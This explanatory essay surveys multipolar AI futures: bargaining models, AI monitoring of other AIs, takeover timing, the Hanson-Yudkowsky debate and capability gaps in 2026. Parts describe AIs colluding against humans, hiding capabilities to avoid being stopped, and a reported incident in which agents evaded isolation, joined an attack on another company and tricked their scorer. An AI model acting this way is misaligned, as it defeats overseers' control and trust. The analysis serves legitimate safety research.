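Carlsmith compared this picture to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. He attributed the most hopeful view, that evolution is moving towards God, to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, and rejected it. When a listener suggested that a competitive world might contain valuable things nobody has yet imagined, Carlsmith thought that any particular good was unlikely to appear by accident unless it was somehow connected to power.

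### Would these be the values people care about?

Several readers accepted that AIs might trade, keep promises and form alliances, but doubted that this would preserve what people value. One compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements. Those features are useful, but the reader didn't care about corporations for their own sake and thought a world containing only corporations would be dead.

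For example, a person can treat a friend well because she cares about him or because it benefits her. Her behaviour may look the same for years, but if she is only after the benefits, she will betray him when that benefits her more. Millidge could reply that evolution did turn useful behaviour into real affection, at least in humans and probably in other mammals. But those animals couldn't have worked out the advantages of friendship for themselves. An AI that can plan strategically might get the same advantages without caring about anyone, just as it might explore without being curious.

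One reader also accused Millidge of mistaking a way to achieve a goal for the best way to achieve it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI would do science and create art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it perceives into simpler patterns. Science and art might help with that goal, but the AI could do far better by building devices that produced encrypted strings of zeros and then revealed the key, because an apparently random stream would suddenly become trivial to compress. In the same way, friendship may work better than constant fighting but worse than something stranger, such as an AI giving every new chip it acquires to another copy of itself.

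A further objection is that evolution could have solved the same problems in other ways. One reader imagined tool-using social animals whose instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs are for walking but have little else in common. Another reader replied that recurrence is a matter of degree. Affection can mean just associating a companion with food, or it can mean enjoying their company, sharing rituals and wanting them to do well. The simpler version is more likely to recur among AIs, but it is less like the affection people want to preserve.

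### Some value, or human interests

The claim that a competitive world of AIs would contain something of value is easily confused with the claim that humans would do well in it. If conscious AIs formed deep friendships after humanity had died out, only the first claim would be true. If unconscious machines looked after a small, comfortable human population, human interests would survive even though the AI society itself contained nothing of value.

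Millidge's argument supports the claim that competition produces cooperative minds much more than the claim that it produces recognisable ones. In his replies to readers, he accepted that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans or lead to values we consider good. In his essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, published a month after the talk, he granted that AIs that help people could lose to AIs that don't. He added that AIs might drift away from human interests just by learning from one another, since almost every direction of change leads away from those interests. He also suggested that rival AIs could agree to share the universe in proportion to their power, which would leave humans with a very small share if they had very little power.

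One reader noted that human kindness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. Some people care about animals that can do nothing for them, so concern can spread beyond the relationships in which it evolved, but it hasn't spread far enough to protect most animals from human demand for land and food.

Carlsmith offers another reason not to trust competition just because it produced us. He imagines a process that makes bigger and bigger fish, each eating the one before. A middle-sized fish can be glad the process got as far as making it and still want the process to stop. He also does not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem, because even if there are moral truths that any very intelligent mind would discover, competition could favour minds that know what is right and don't act on it.

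Millidge admitted he had no good answers for protecting people. He suggested making as many AIs as possible at least partly aligned, so that the values they share would be decent towards humans, and linking human brains to computers so that people could take part in AI society. One reader thought humans would be dead before any of this mattered. People often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. This works among humans, but selfish rivals that can copy themselves quickly could exploit it.

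*The Selfish Machine* gives a more promising reason to think human interests could survive, at least for a while. Where people decide which AIs to keep and copy, they can choose traits such as docility, obedience and non-aggression, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AIs. But the paper warns of grave danger if AIs begin to reproduce and compete without human supervision. The protection depends on people controlling the selection, so it would disappear in an independent AI society like the one Millidge describes. The docile AIs that people would choose might also have little of the anger, envy and independence that he expects competition to produce.

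## The view that several rival AIs are safer than one

People might survive among AIs that don't care about them if those AIs keep one another in check. In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity is probably safer with several superintelligences than with one. They assume that every such AI seeks power, and suppose for illustration that each has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity then has a 10% chance of a good outcome if one AI defeats all the others, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will share its values.

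Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people could survive with a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, which might be well short of a majority. Even with fewer allies, people could join a coalition, as small states do in international politics. People's chances depend greatly on how large the critical mass is, as the table shows for twenty AIs.

| Aligned AIs needed to protect people | Chance that at least this many of the twenty are aligned |
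|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

With a 10% chance that any one AI is aligned, twenty rival AIs are safer than a single AI if people need only four of them to be aligned, and more dangerous if people need five. The outcomes also differ, because one aligned superintelligence with no rivals could devote the whole future to what people value, while a few aligned AIs among twenty might only keep people alive.

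The table assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all twenty AIs could turn out misaligned, and having twenty would then be no safer than having one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also acknowledge that rival AIs might fight one another indefinitely and kill people as bystanders, a danger that a single ruler would not pose. They call their preference for several AIs tentative, and most of their paper is about how likely it is that there will be several.

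### Protection from AIs that don't care

Rivalry might help people even if none of the AIs is on their side. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argued that an AI might stop a rival from exterminating humanity just because the extermination would make the rival stronger. An AI might also deal with its more dangerous competitors first, which would give people time to recover. Wu cited a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman profits.

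Wu's argument about well-meaning AIs is more convincing. An AI that tries to make people happy might misunderstand happiness and keep everyone on drugs. Nobody could correct it if it ruled alone, but other AIs could limit the damage, punish it under rules agreed in advance and help to repair the harm. This protection requires only that the AIs make different mistakes, whereas fighting between AIs protects people only while it doesn't hurt them.

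Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a reason for selfish AIs to treat people fairly well. His example is an AI that needs zinc owned by people to make paperclips. Stealing the zinc is cheaper than buying it, but the AI is better off buying than stealing and then losing internet access or electricity as punishment. It therefore buys the zinc if people can credibly threaten that punishment.

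Thompson then supposed that the AI is too strong to punish but that people can move to a rival's territory. If they produce 100 units a year, an AI that takes 90 collects that amount only once if everybody then leaves, while an AI that takes 40 and keeps its population collects 120 over three years. Competition for residents therefore limits how much each AI takes.

Even an AI with no rivals might leave people something, because those who lose everything produce less the next year. If the AI has no lasting stake in humanity, people could refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays them in advance. People are worse off in each successive case, but Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can't punish or escape.

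In all these cases, people produce something the AI wants. An AI that could produce more by using the same land and energy itself would have no reason to compete for residents, however patient it was.

### What competing AIs would pay for human help

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, modelled what happens as AIs come to need people less. Mutualism is a term from biology for a relationship that benefits both partners, and capability asymmetry means that the AI is far more capable than people. In the model, people benefit if they are better off than before AI existed, and the AI benefits if it does better than it would without people.

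Bargaining doesn't guarantee mutualism, because it assures each side only of its "disagreement point", which is what that side would have if they failed to agree. People's disagreement point could be much worse than life before AI, since an AI might seize their land or outbid them for energy. They could then accept a deal that left them poorer than if AI had never existed.

In the model, people get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and an AI keeps the remaining 1 − *x*. If people get enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the AI produces κ(1 − *x*) of whatever it wants, where κ is its capability. If it keeps everything and works without people, it produces κθ. The fraction θ measures its independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

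An AI that doesn't care about people gains from working with them only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so it will never pay them more than 1 − θ. Capability cancels out of this comparison. An extremely capable AI that still needed people might pay them well, while a less capable one that didn't need them might pay nothing.

If several AIs want to work with humanity but humanity can work with only one, each AI raises its offer until winning is worth no more than losing, which happens when the offer reaches 1 − θ. The table uses Mohseni's formula for human welfare and the assumption that AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands. People would then need a third of all resources to live as well as they did before.

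| AI's independence (θ) | Highest share that rivals would offer | People's welfare at that share (before AI = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 144% |
| 50% | 50% | 123% |
| 67% | 33% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% |
| 100% | 0% | no deal |

Rivalry greatly benefits people in the first row. Suppose they need 5% of resources to go on working and would lose 80% of their previous welfare without an agreement. A single AI with overwhelming bargaining power would then give them 5%, while competing AIs would give them 80%. But once independence passes two-thirds, even the highest offer leaves people worse off than before AI. Adding more rivals doesn't help, because rivals bid only for what they need.

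People must also avoid undercutting one another. If an AI can buy the same help from several human groups, they compete until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni computed an example in which 5% of people control something the AI depends on, such as computer chips. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 92%, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The other 95% already need a strongly aligned AI to stay better off when its independence is 50%. The majority fares worse because Mohseni assumed it had less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

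### When the AIs no longer need people

People can also bargain by threatening to destroy some of what an AI produces. Suppose an independent AI could produce 100 units with all the world's resources, and people could destroy 40 units if it refused to deal with them. It would rather give up a third of its resources than lose 40% of its output. If it could produce 1,000 units and people could still destroy only 40, it would give up at most 4% of its resources. To keep the same share, people would therefore have to be able to destroy more as AIs became able to produce more. Mohseni doesn't count a deal based on threats alone as mutualism, because the AI would do better without people.

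Without either kind of leverage, people depend on the AI's alignment. Mohseni represents alignment as the weight the AI gives to human welfare, with the rest going to its own goal. For a fully independent AI in the example above, this weight must be at least 84% when κ is 10 and 98% when κ is 100. These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the required weight approaches 100% as capability grows.

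That conclusion holds only if the AI's goals are insatiable, so that as it becomes more capable, extra resources keep being worth more to it than to people. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Near-perfect alignment was necessary in 42% of them when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. An AI with modest goals could still be a problem if it didn't care enough about people to let them correct it.

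The model also assumes that, as AIs become more capable, they need people less, bargain harder and have less to fear from a conflict, while people have more. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, or an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking human land or energy might leave people as well off as before. Mohseni accepts both possibilities, but notes that AIs with insatiable goals would want what people have.

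An AI can't easily promise to keep paying people once it is strong enough to break the promise, so people might use their leverage while they still have it to halt a transition that could have benefited both sides. They would also need to know when to halt it. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is aligned. Mohseni shows that tests would then fail to reveal capability if hiding it has little downside for the AI and highly capable AIs are not too common. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AIs to future terms early, while people can still refuse to continue the transition.

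### Can AIs police one another?

Wu's hope that AIs will punish other AIs that break the rules depends on who does the monitoring. In Mohseni's model of selection, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants give some of their resources to people and misaligned ones give none, so the misaligned ones grow faster unless somebody penalises them.

Suppose aligned variants give people 30% of their resources, while monitors catch 80% of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned variants then lose 40% on average, which is more than aligned variants give up, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors caught only half of the misaligned variants, the average loss would be 25%, and misaligned variants would take over.

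If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. In this example, misaligned variants die out if they start below 25% of the population and take over if they start above it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, 90% of the AIs are misaligned, so on these numbers the friendly 10% would shrink and would not provide lasting protection.

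Having several caring AIs doesn't solve the problem, because each would prefer that the others spend their resources on people's welfare. Those that do spend them grow more slowly. Mohseni shows that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than before AI. In a simulated transition, average human welfare fell below its starting level about three-quarters of the way through when the mix of AIs stayed fixed, but less than a third of the way through when selection was fast.

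This argument depends on the assumption that an AI's growth depends on the resources it keeps, which may not hold while people choose which AIs to copy. An aligned AI could also save resources now and give them to people later, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption suggests, though people would still need food and land in the meantime. Competition might change an AI's values as well as how many copies of it exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an aligned AI may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

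Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. This seems right, but people alone would struggle to monitor AIs much more capable than themselves.

### An alliance that leaves people out

Rival AIs could keep what they offer people by agreeing not to compete, and they gain more from such an agreement when the rivalry benefits people more. Take the first row of the bidding table, and suppose there are two AIs, each able to produce 100 units with all the resources and human help. The winner gives people 80% of the resources and produces 20 units with the rest. The loser also produces 20 units, working without people. If they agreed to offer people only 5%, the winner would produce 95 units and the loser would still produce 20. The winner could then give the loser 37.5 units, leaving each with 57.5.

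AIs may reach such agreements more easily than people would, as Dai suggested, even if they don't share a goal. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) lists two scenarios among the possible outcomes with several AIs: the AIs collude against humans, or humans try to play the AIs off against one another. Its formal results cover only one AI and one human side, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

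An alliance of AIs against people could be hard to sustain. Each member could gain by secretly offering people a better deal. A weak AI might also fear that partners who had excluded people would do the same to it. And if twenty AIs with different aims took over together, each would get only part of the world, which makes a joint takeover less attractive to each of them than ruling alone. People could make an alliance harder by banning secret coordination and rewarding AIs that report it, much as a dictator rewards informers. But dictatorships tend to suffer coups eventually, so these measures might only delay an alliance.

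In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the incident is some evidence that AIs can get around attempts to keep them apart. It is only weak evidence about how rivals would behave, because the agents all came from one developer and had little to compete over. METR found that those with impossible tasks shared the goal of tricking the program that scored their work. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

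### A balance of power among others

Carlsmith has asked whether a balance of power helps those who have no power. His question arises from "value fragility", the claim that even slightly different values lead to very different worlds when powerful agents pursue them to the extreme. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, three might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which is no better for someone who cares about none of these.

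Many people feel that a balance of power among AIs would still help, and Carlsmith looked for reasons why it might. One of the AIs might happen to share a given person's values, but a near match isn't enough if small differences matter as much as value fragility implies. Rivals might stop one another from pursuing any goal to the extreme, or their constant contact might produce something healthier than each would create alone. Carlsmith thought the last idea was worth exploring, but he had not found a strong argument that either effect would make the future better for someone without power.

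Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mainly discuss whether people survive and keep some influence, which is a separate question. The case for rivalry is much stronger if people keep even a small share of power, because they could use it for what they value.

### Labour, capital, law and force

Labour gives people bargaining power as long as AIs need it and workers don't undercut one another. Rivalry helps most here, since several AIs competing for workers will pay more for the same work than a single AI would. This bargaining power can't be the basis of a permanent safety case unless some human work remains necessary.

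People who own capital could still earn an income from it, as Davidson argued. But they could bargain with it only if AIs couldn't build it, buy it elsewhere or seize it. People who owned nothing would depend on the owners' generosity.

Law could protect both property and people who own none. Rival AIs might support such law for their own safety, as Hanson expects brain emulations to do, but they could write laws that protect only one another. Mohseni argues that rights to trade and own property restrain an AI only while it gains more by respecting them than by violating them. If humans no longer have leverage, an AI must enforce the law or have the constraint built into it, so people again depend on alignment.

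Once AIs can do without human labour, the safety case therefore depends most on force, in the broad sense of the ability to impose serious penalties. Thompson's examples of sanctions include fines and limits on electricity and computing power. People would have to be able to apply these without the target's consent, or have aligned AIs strong enough to do it for them. They would also have to keep AIs out of human conflicts. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* points out that a human faction that fears its rivals might try to win an AI over to its side first, so safety also requires institutions under which no faction gains by unleashing an AI against another.

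## Will several AI systems stay close in capability?

Rival AIs can restrain one another, or eliminate what people value through competition, only while none is far ahead. In 2008 blog posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. Those posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### The 2008 debate

In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that would take weeks or hours and happen inside one project. He thought an AI that could do AI research would make itself smarter, and so better at AI research. It could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

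Hanson expected something closer to the Industrial Revolution. In his view, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it, many people improve many technologies over decades and build on each other's inventions. He doubted that a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources could find one big innovation in software design and pull far ahead of everyone else. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's later description of this small-team scenario.

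To explain his doubts, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, pitching an investor on a plan to build tools that help improve one another, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do so. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

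Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools didn't feed back into his team's abilities strongly enough. He called what was missing "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped researchers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would be improving the researcher. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about AI that does its own research, but better evidence that being years ahead in understanding a technology doesn't guarantee control of it.

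Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what determines the gap between the best competitor and the second best. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round helps a competitor win the next. It tends to be small if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or buy parts from one another. Hanson noted that the earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while the first farmers and industrialists gained a much smaller advantage. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected leaks to limit the leader's advantage in AI too. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's factors but put most weight on recursivity and on how early wins lead to later ones.

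By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating whether takeoff would happen in one project or across the whole economy as a research question. *New report*, which announced his technical paper on the subject, connected this question to how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the question into a comparison of three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leading AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable a rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to make itself safe. Lag is how far the rival's development runs behind the leader's. In their simplest model, the leader attacks as soon as it can and ends up alone if

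attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second AI arrives 30 days after the first and needs 10 days to protect itself. The first AI then has 40 days from its own arrival to complete an attack. Slower attacks therefore favour several survivors, while slower defences or longer lags favour one. Starting first is an advantage, because even a rival that can defend as quickly as the leader can attack loses if it starts later.

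The rule doesn't include the length of takeoff, because the model assumes it is the same for both AIs. A slow takeoff could still help rivals by shortening the lag, for example if it gave them time to copy the leader's methods.

Nobody knows the three times, and the model's outcome depends heavily on them. If the lag averages 60 days, attack 6 days and defence 3, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, attack 30 and defence 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose these numbers only as illustrations. They provisionally thought attack time was fairly likely to be shorter than defence time, and also fairly likely to be shorter than the lag. Either would produce a single winner in their simple model.

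The argument for expecting fast attacks comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds one flaw at random out of a hundred, there is only a 1% chance that both find the same one. Defence may gain the advantage as both sides invest more, since a defender who has fixed nearly every flaw leaves little to exploit. Having more developers should shorten the lag by filling the gap between the leader and the rest, but a sudden jump in capability could lengthen it.

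A leading system that could attack its rivals might still choose not to. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack were worth 60, the same as peace, any chance of success would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore think that penalties for failure, such as losing access to trade, would make it more likely that several systems would survive.

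Having more rivals also discourages attack, because a leader that wants to rule alone has to defeat all of them. If its chance of defeating each rival is 80%, independent of the others, its chance of defeating all of them is 33% with five rivals and only about 1% with twenty. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead also has a strong reason to build defences first, since another AI may already be preparing to attack it.

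Uncertainty about who is stronger may do less to prevent war between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that rival AIs would reliably settle their differences by bargaining. If the weaker one gave up resources in exchange for peace, the stronger one would have even more to attack with later. But they acknowledge that large gains from trade could give the stronger one a reason to keep its word.

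The AIs in the model act on their own and treat one another as targets. But a company that leads in AI today needs electricity, chips from suppliers and permission from a government, and it usually wants to win customers more than to destroy its competitors. The model is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting what such a company would do.

### How close developers were in 2026

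Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

The leading company changed less often than the leading model, because a company's new model often replaced its own earlier one at the top. In Epoch's table, OpenAI had the top-scoring model from December 2025 to June 2026, though sometimes by a tiny margin. ProPakistani, a news site, reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch recalculates old scores when it adds models and benchmarks, and in a later version of the index GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error for each score runs from about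 158 to about 170, so the two models were effectively tied.

The table below uses Epoch's scores to show how long each developer took to match a level another developer had already reached. It covers each developer's highest-scoring model as of mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Best score | Release date | First model to score as high | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 23 April 2026 | its own | none |
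| Anthropic | 161.0 | 9 June 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Google | 155.1 | 19 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | 154.6 | 8 April 2026 | 11 December 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba (China) | 153.2 | 19 May 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai (China) | 152.7 | 16 June 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 7 months |

Google was only two weeks behind in February, but four months later it had not released a higher-scoring model, and OpenAI was six points ahead. A company that is close behind at one release can therefore fall further behind afterwards.

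The two Chinese delays are consistent with the record since 2023. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Z.ai's model is also open, so anyone can download and run it. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open models trailed the best models by four months. Z.ai took seven months to catch up, but the margin of error on its score runs from 149 to nearly 160, so the delay could be less than two months. Open models limit how far the leader can get ahead of everyone else. If the best open model is a few months behind, many companies and governments can run something nearly as good as the leader's system, provided they have enough computers.

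These figures are good evidence that released models were close in capability in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about power. Of two companies with equally good models, one may have much more computing power to run them on, and so get much more useful work from them. A company could also keep its best model to itself, as UberTool planned to do, and be further ahead than public scores suggest.

### When AI does the research

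Yudkowsky's forecast is about what happens once AI takes over AI research, so close competition before then doesn't contradict it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) gave reasons to expect research to become much faster. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. But the computing power used to train the best models had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training run added roughly another threefold gain each year, by Anthropic's informal estimate. Together, these trends were equivalent to multiplying computing power more than 30-fold each year.

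Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start growing roughly as fast as AI's share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expected the largest speedups in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

Their argument is about how fast the whole field moves, which doesn't determine how far apart its members are. Suppose one laboratory is two months of progress ahead of another. If AI doubles the speed of both on the same day, the second laboratory will reach the first one's current position in one month instead of two. But if the leader keeps its best AI to itself and only its speed doubles, it will be eight months of progress ahead after half a year.

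The capability gap from the two-month lead also depends on how fast AI improves. In the next table, capability is a countable quantity, such as the amount of research an AI can do in a day, and the rival follows the leader's path two months later.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| 2 weeks | about 20 times |

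The 20-fold advantage arises only if the leader enters the fast period two months before its rival. If both laboratories instead switch on the same day from doubling capability every four months to doubling it every two weeks, the leader's advantage stays at 1.4 times and its lead shrinks from two months to one week. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about which of these cases is more likely. Leaks, shared tools and AI systems that anyone can rent would spread the speed-up quickly, while a secret system that mainly improves itself would not.

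In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI was doing more of the company's research. Each company measured this itself, and only within its own laboratory, so the reports don't show whether either was pulling ahead of the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of AI improving itself.

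Epoch's data to June 2026 don't show the best models staying on top for longer, which we would expect if AI research were already widening the lead. The three longest spells at the top since GPT-4's all began in 2024, and the longest lasted 98 days. The longest that began in 2025 lasted 61 days, and no model released since had beaten that. This is evidence against any large, lasting advantage in released models by that date, but it doesn't rule out a lead in private systems or a sudden jump later.

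### Turning a lead into lasting control

A 20-fold advantage in research helps the leader take control only if the leader can act on it before the rival catches up or protects itself. Suppose disabling the rival would take an AI at the rival's level 100 days, with 60 for planning and 40 for physical work that better planning can't speed up. The rival arrives 60 days after the leader and needs 15 more days to secure itself, so the leader has 75 days.

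A leader with a 1.4-fold advantage needs 43 days for planning and 40 for physical work, so it misses the 75-day deadline by eight days. With a 20-fold advantage, planning takes three days and the attack succeeds with a month to spare. But if the physical work takes 80 days, even a leader with a 20-fold advantage misses the deadline by eight days. Intelligence helps less when the slowest step is building factories or moving equipment.

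Bostrom gave more weight to the advantage a leader could gain from a fast final stage. In an example from *Superintelligence* that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, one project has a six-month lead over its rival and takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach a "crossover" point and only three more to finish. It therefore becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive advantage.

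Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answered that only the three times matter in their simple model, so how progress is distributed within takeoff makes no difference. But they granted that the chance of winning might depend on relative capability, in which case Bostrom's point would matter. This dependence seems likely, because a much more capable attacker should be able to find faster attacks and get through defences that would stop an equal.

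To gain lasting control over other countries, a country would probably have to overcome their nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that such efforts could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Espionage would help large states more than small ones, because stolen AI is more useful to a rival with enough computers to run it.

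An attack on another company's AI might need only software, while disarming a nuclear power would require a lot of equipment that works the first time. A two-month lead could therefore be long enough to eliminate some competitors but far too short to subdue the strongest states. In that case, the likely result would be fewer rivals, each backed by a government.

### Observations that would favour each forecast

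The lead changed seventeen times in a little over two years, which supports Hanson's expectation that good ideas in AI spread quickly, at least while AI progress continues at its recent speed. The evidence for his view would be stronger if AI clearly accelerated research and several laboratories reported the same acceleration within weeks of one another. His view would also gain support if open models kept up during that period, or if AI became so good at finding and repairing software flaws that defenders could secure themselves in days.

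Yudkowsky's forecast would look stronger if one developer widened its lead over a year, especially if outside testers found that its private models were far better than any on sale. It would also look stronger if competitors knew about a major new method but couldn't reproduce it for many months, since that would mean progress had come to depend on a few crucial choices. If attacks improved faster than defences, even a modest lead would become more dangerous.

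A steady gap in months could be misleading, because the same delay means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If Chinese developers stayed seven months behind while capability doubled every four months, American systems would be about 3.4 times as capable as Chinese ones. If capability doubled every month, the same delay would make them 128 times as capable. To remain near-peers during a fast takeoff, rivals would have to keep shortening the delay, so the most informative measurement would track both the delay and the speed of progress.

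## Does selection act on the values of AI systems, and how fast?

If several AI systems stay close in capability, they and their owners will keep competing. Hanson and Bostrom expect this competition to change which values are common. Whether it does depends on what carries over from one system to the next and on who decides which systems to copy.

### What varies, what carries over and who chooses

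The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which *The Selfish Machine* restates. Individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must survive and reproduce more than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to customs, companies or software.

Current AI meets the three conditions for selection to some degree: variation, inheritance and unequal success. Developers train many versions of a model, and customers give the same model different instructions. Developers can copy a finished model exactly, and a new one usually inherits data and training methods from older ones. Some models attract millions of users, while developers withdraw others.

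However, inheritance is much messier in AI than in animals. Companies borrow one another's methods and often make many large changes at once. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection weakens when improvements spread freely between lineages, because the lines of descent become tangled. Training a model from scratch may also lose a trait of the previous model, whether or not anyone wanted to keep it.

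For now, people do most of the selecting among AI systems, with help from automated training. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes training as a fast form of selection, because it strengthens responses that score well and weakens the rest. Developers then decide which version to release, and customers decide which one to pay for. Both judge a model by its answers, test scores and price, since they can't observe its values directly. Selection therefore affects a value only if that value changes something people measure, or tends to accompany a trait that does.

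### How fast a small advantage spreads

The standard description of selection is the replicator equation:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>i</sub> (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *F*),

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is variant *i*'s share of the population, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which that variant multiplies, and *F* is the average rate for the whole population. In words, a variant's share grows faster the more common it already is and the further its growth rate exceeds the average. If all variants multiply at the same rate, their shares stay the same however fast the population grows.

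Suppose a variant starts at 1% of a population and each of its members makes 1% more copies per generation than each of the others. For the variant to reach 99% of the population, its ratio to the rest must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes about 920 generations, and the variant is in the minority for the first half of that time.

| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 99% | With monthly generations | With daily generations |
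|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 770 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 920 | 77 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 96 | 8 years | 3 months |
| 100% | 13 | 13 months | 13 days |

A generation here is the time between one round of copying and the next. Developers typically take months to replace a model, but an automated system could rewrite and test a model's instructions many times a day. Selection on instructions could therefore be hundreds of times faster than selection on models.

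The advantage can also be much larger than 1%. A developer who trains ten versions and releases only the best eliminates the other nine in one step. This selection is very fast, but its direction depends entirely on how the developer ranks the versions.

The calculation assumes that the variant's advantage stays the same as it spreads and that copies inherit it perfectly. Millidge's argument about AI traders gives one reason to doubt the first assumption: a bargaining method may become less profitable once everyone uses it. Experiments can also supply the payoffs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) measured how well three types of language-model agent did against one another and put the results into the replicator equation. In one game, a single type dominated from most starting mixtures.

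### Breeding or blind selection?

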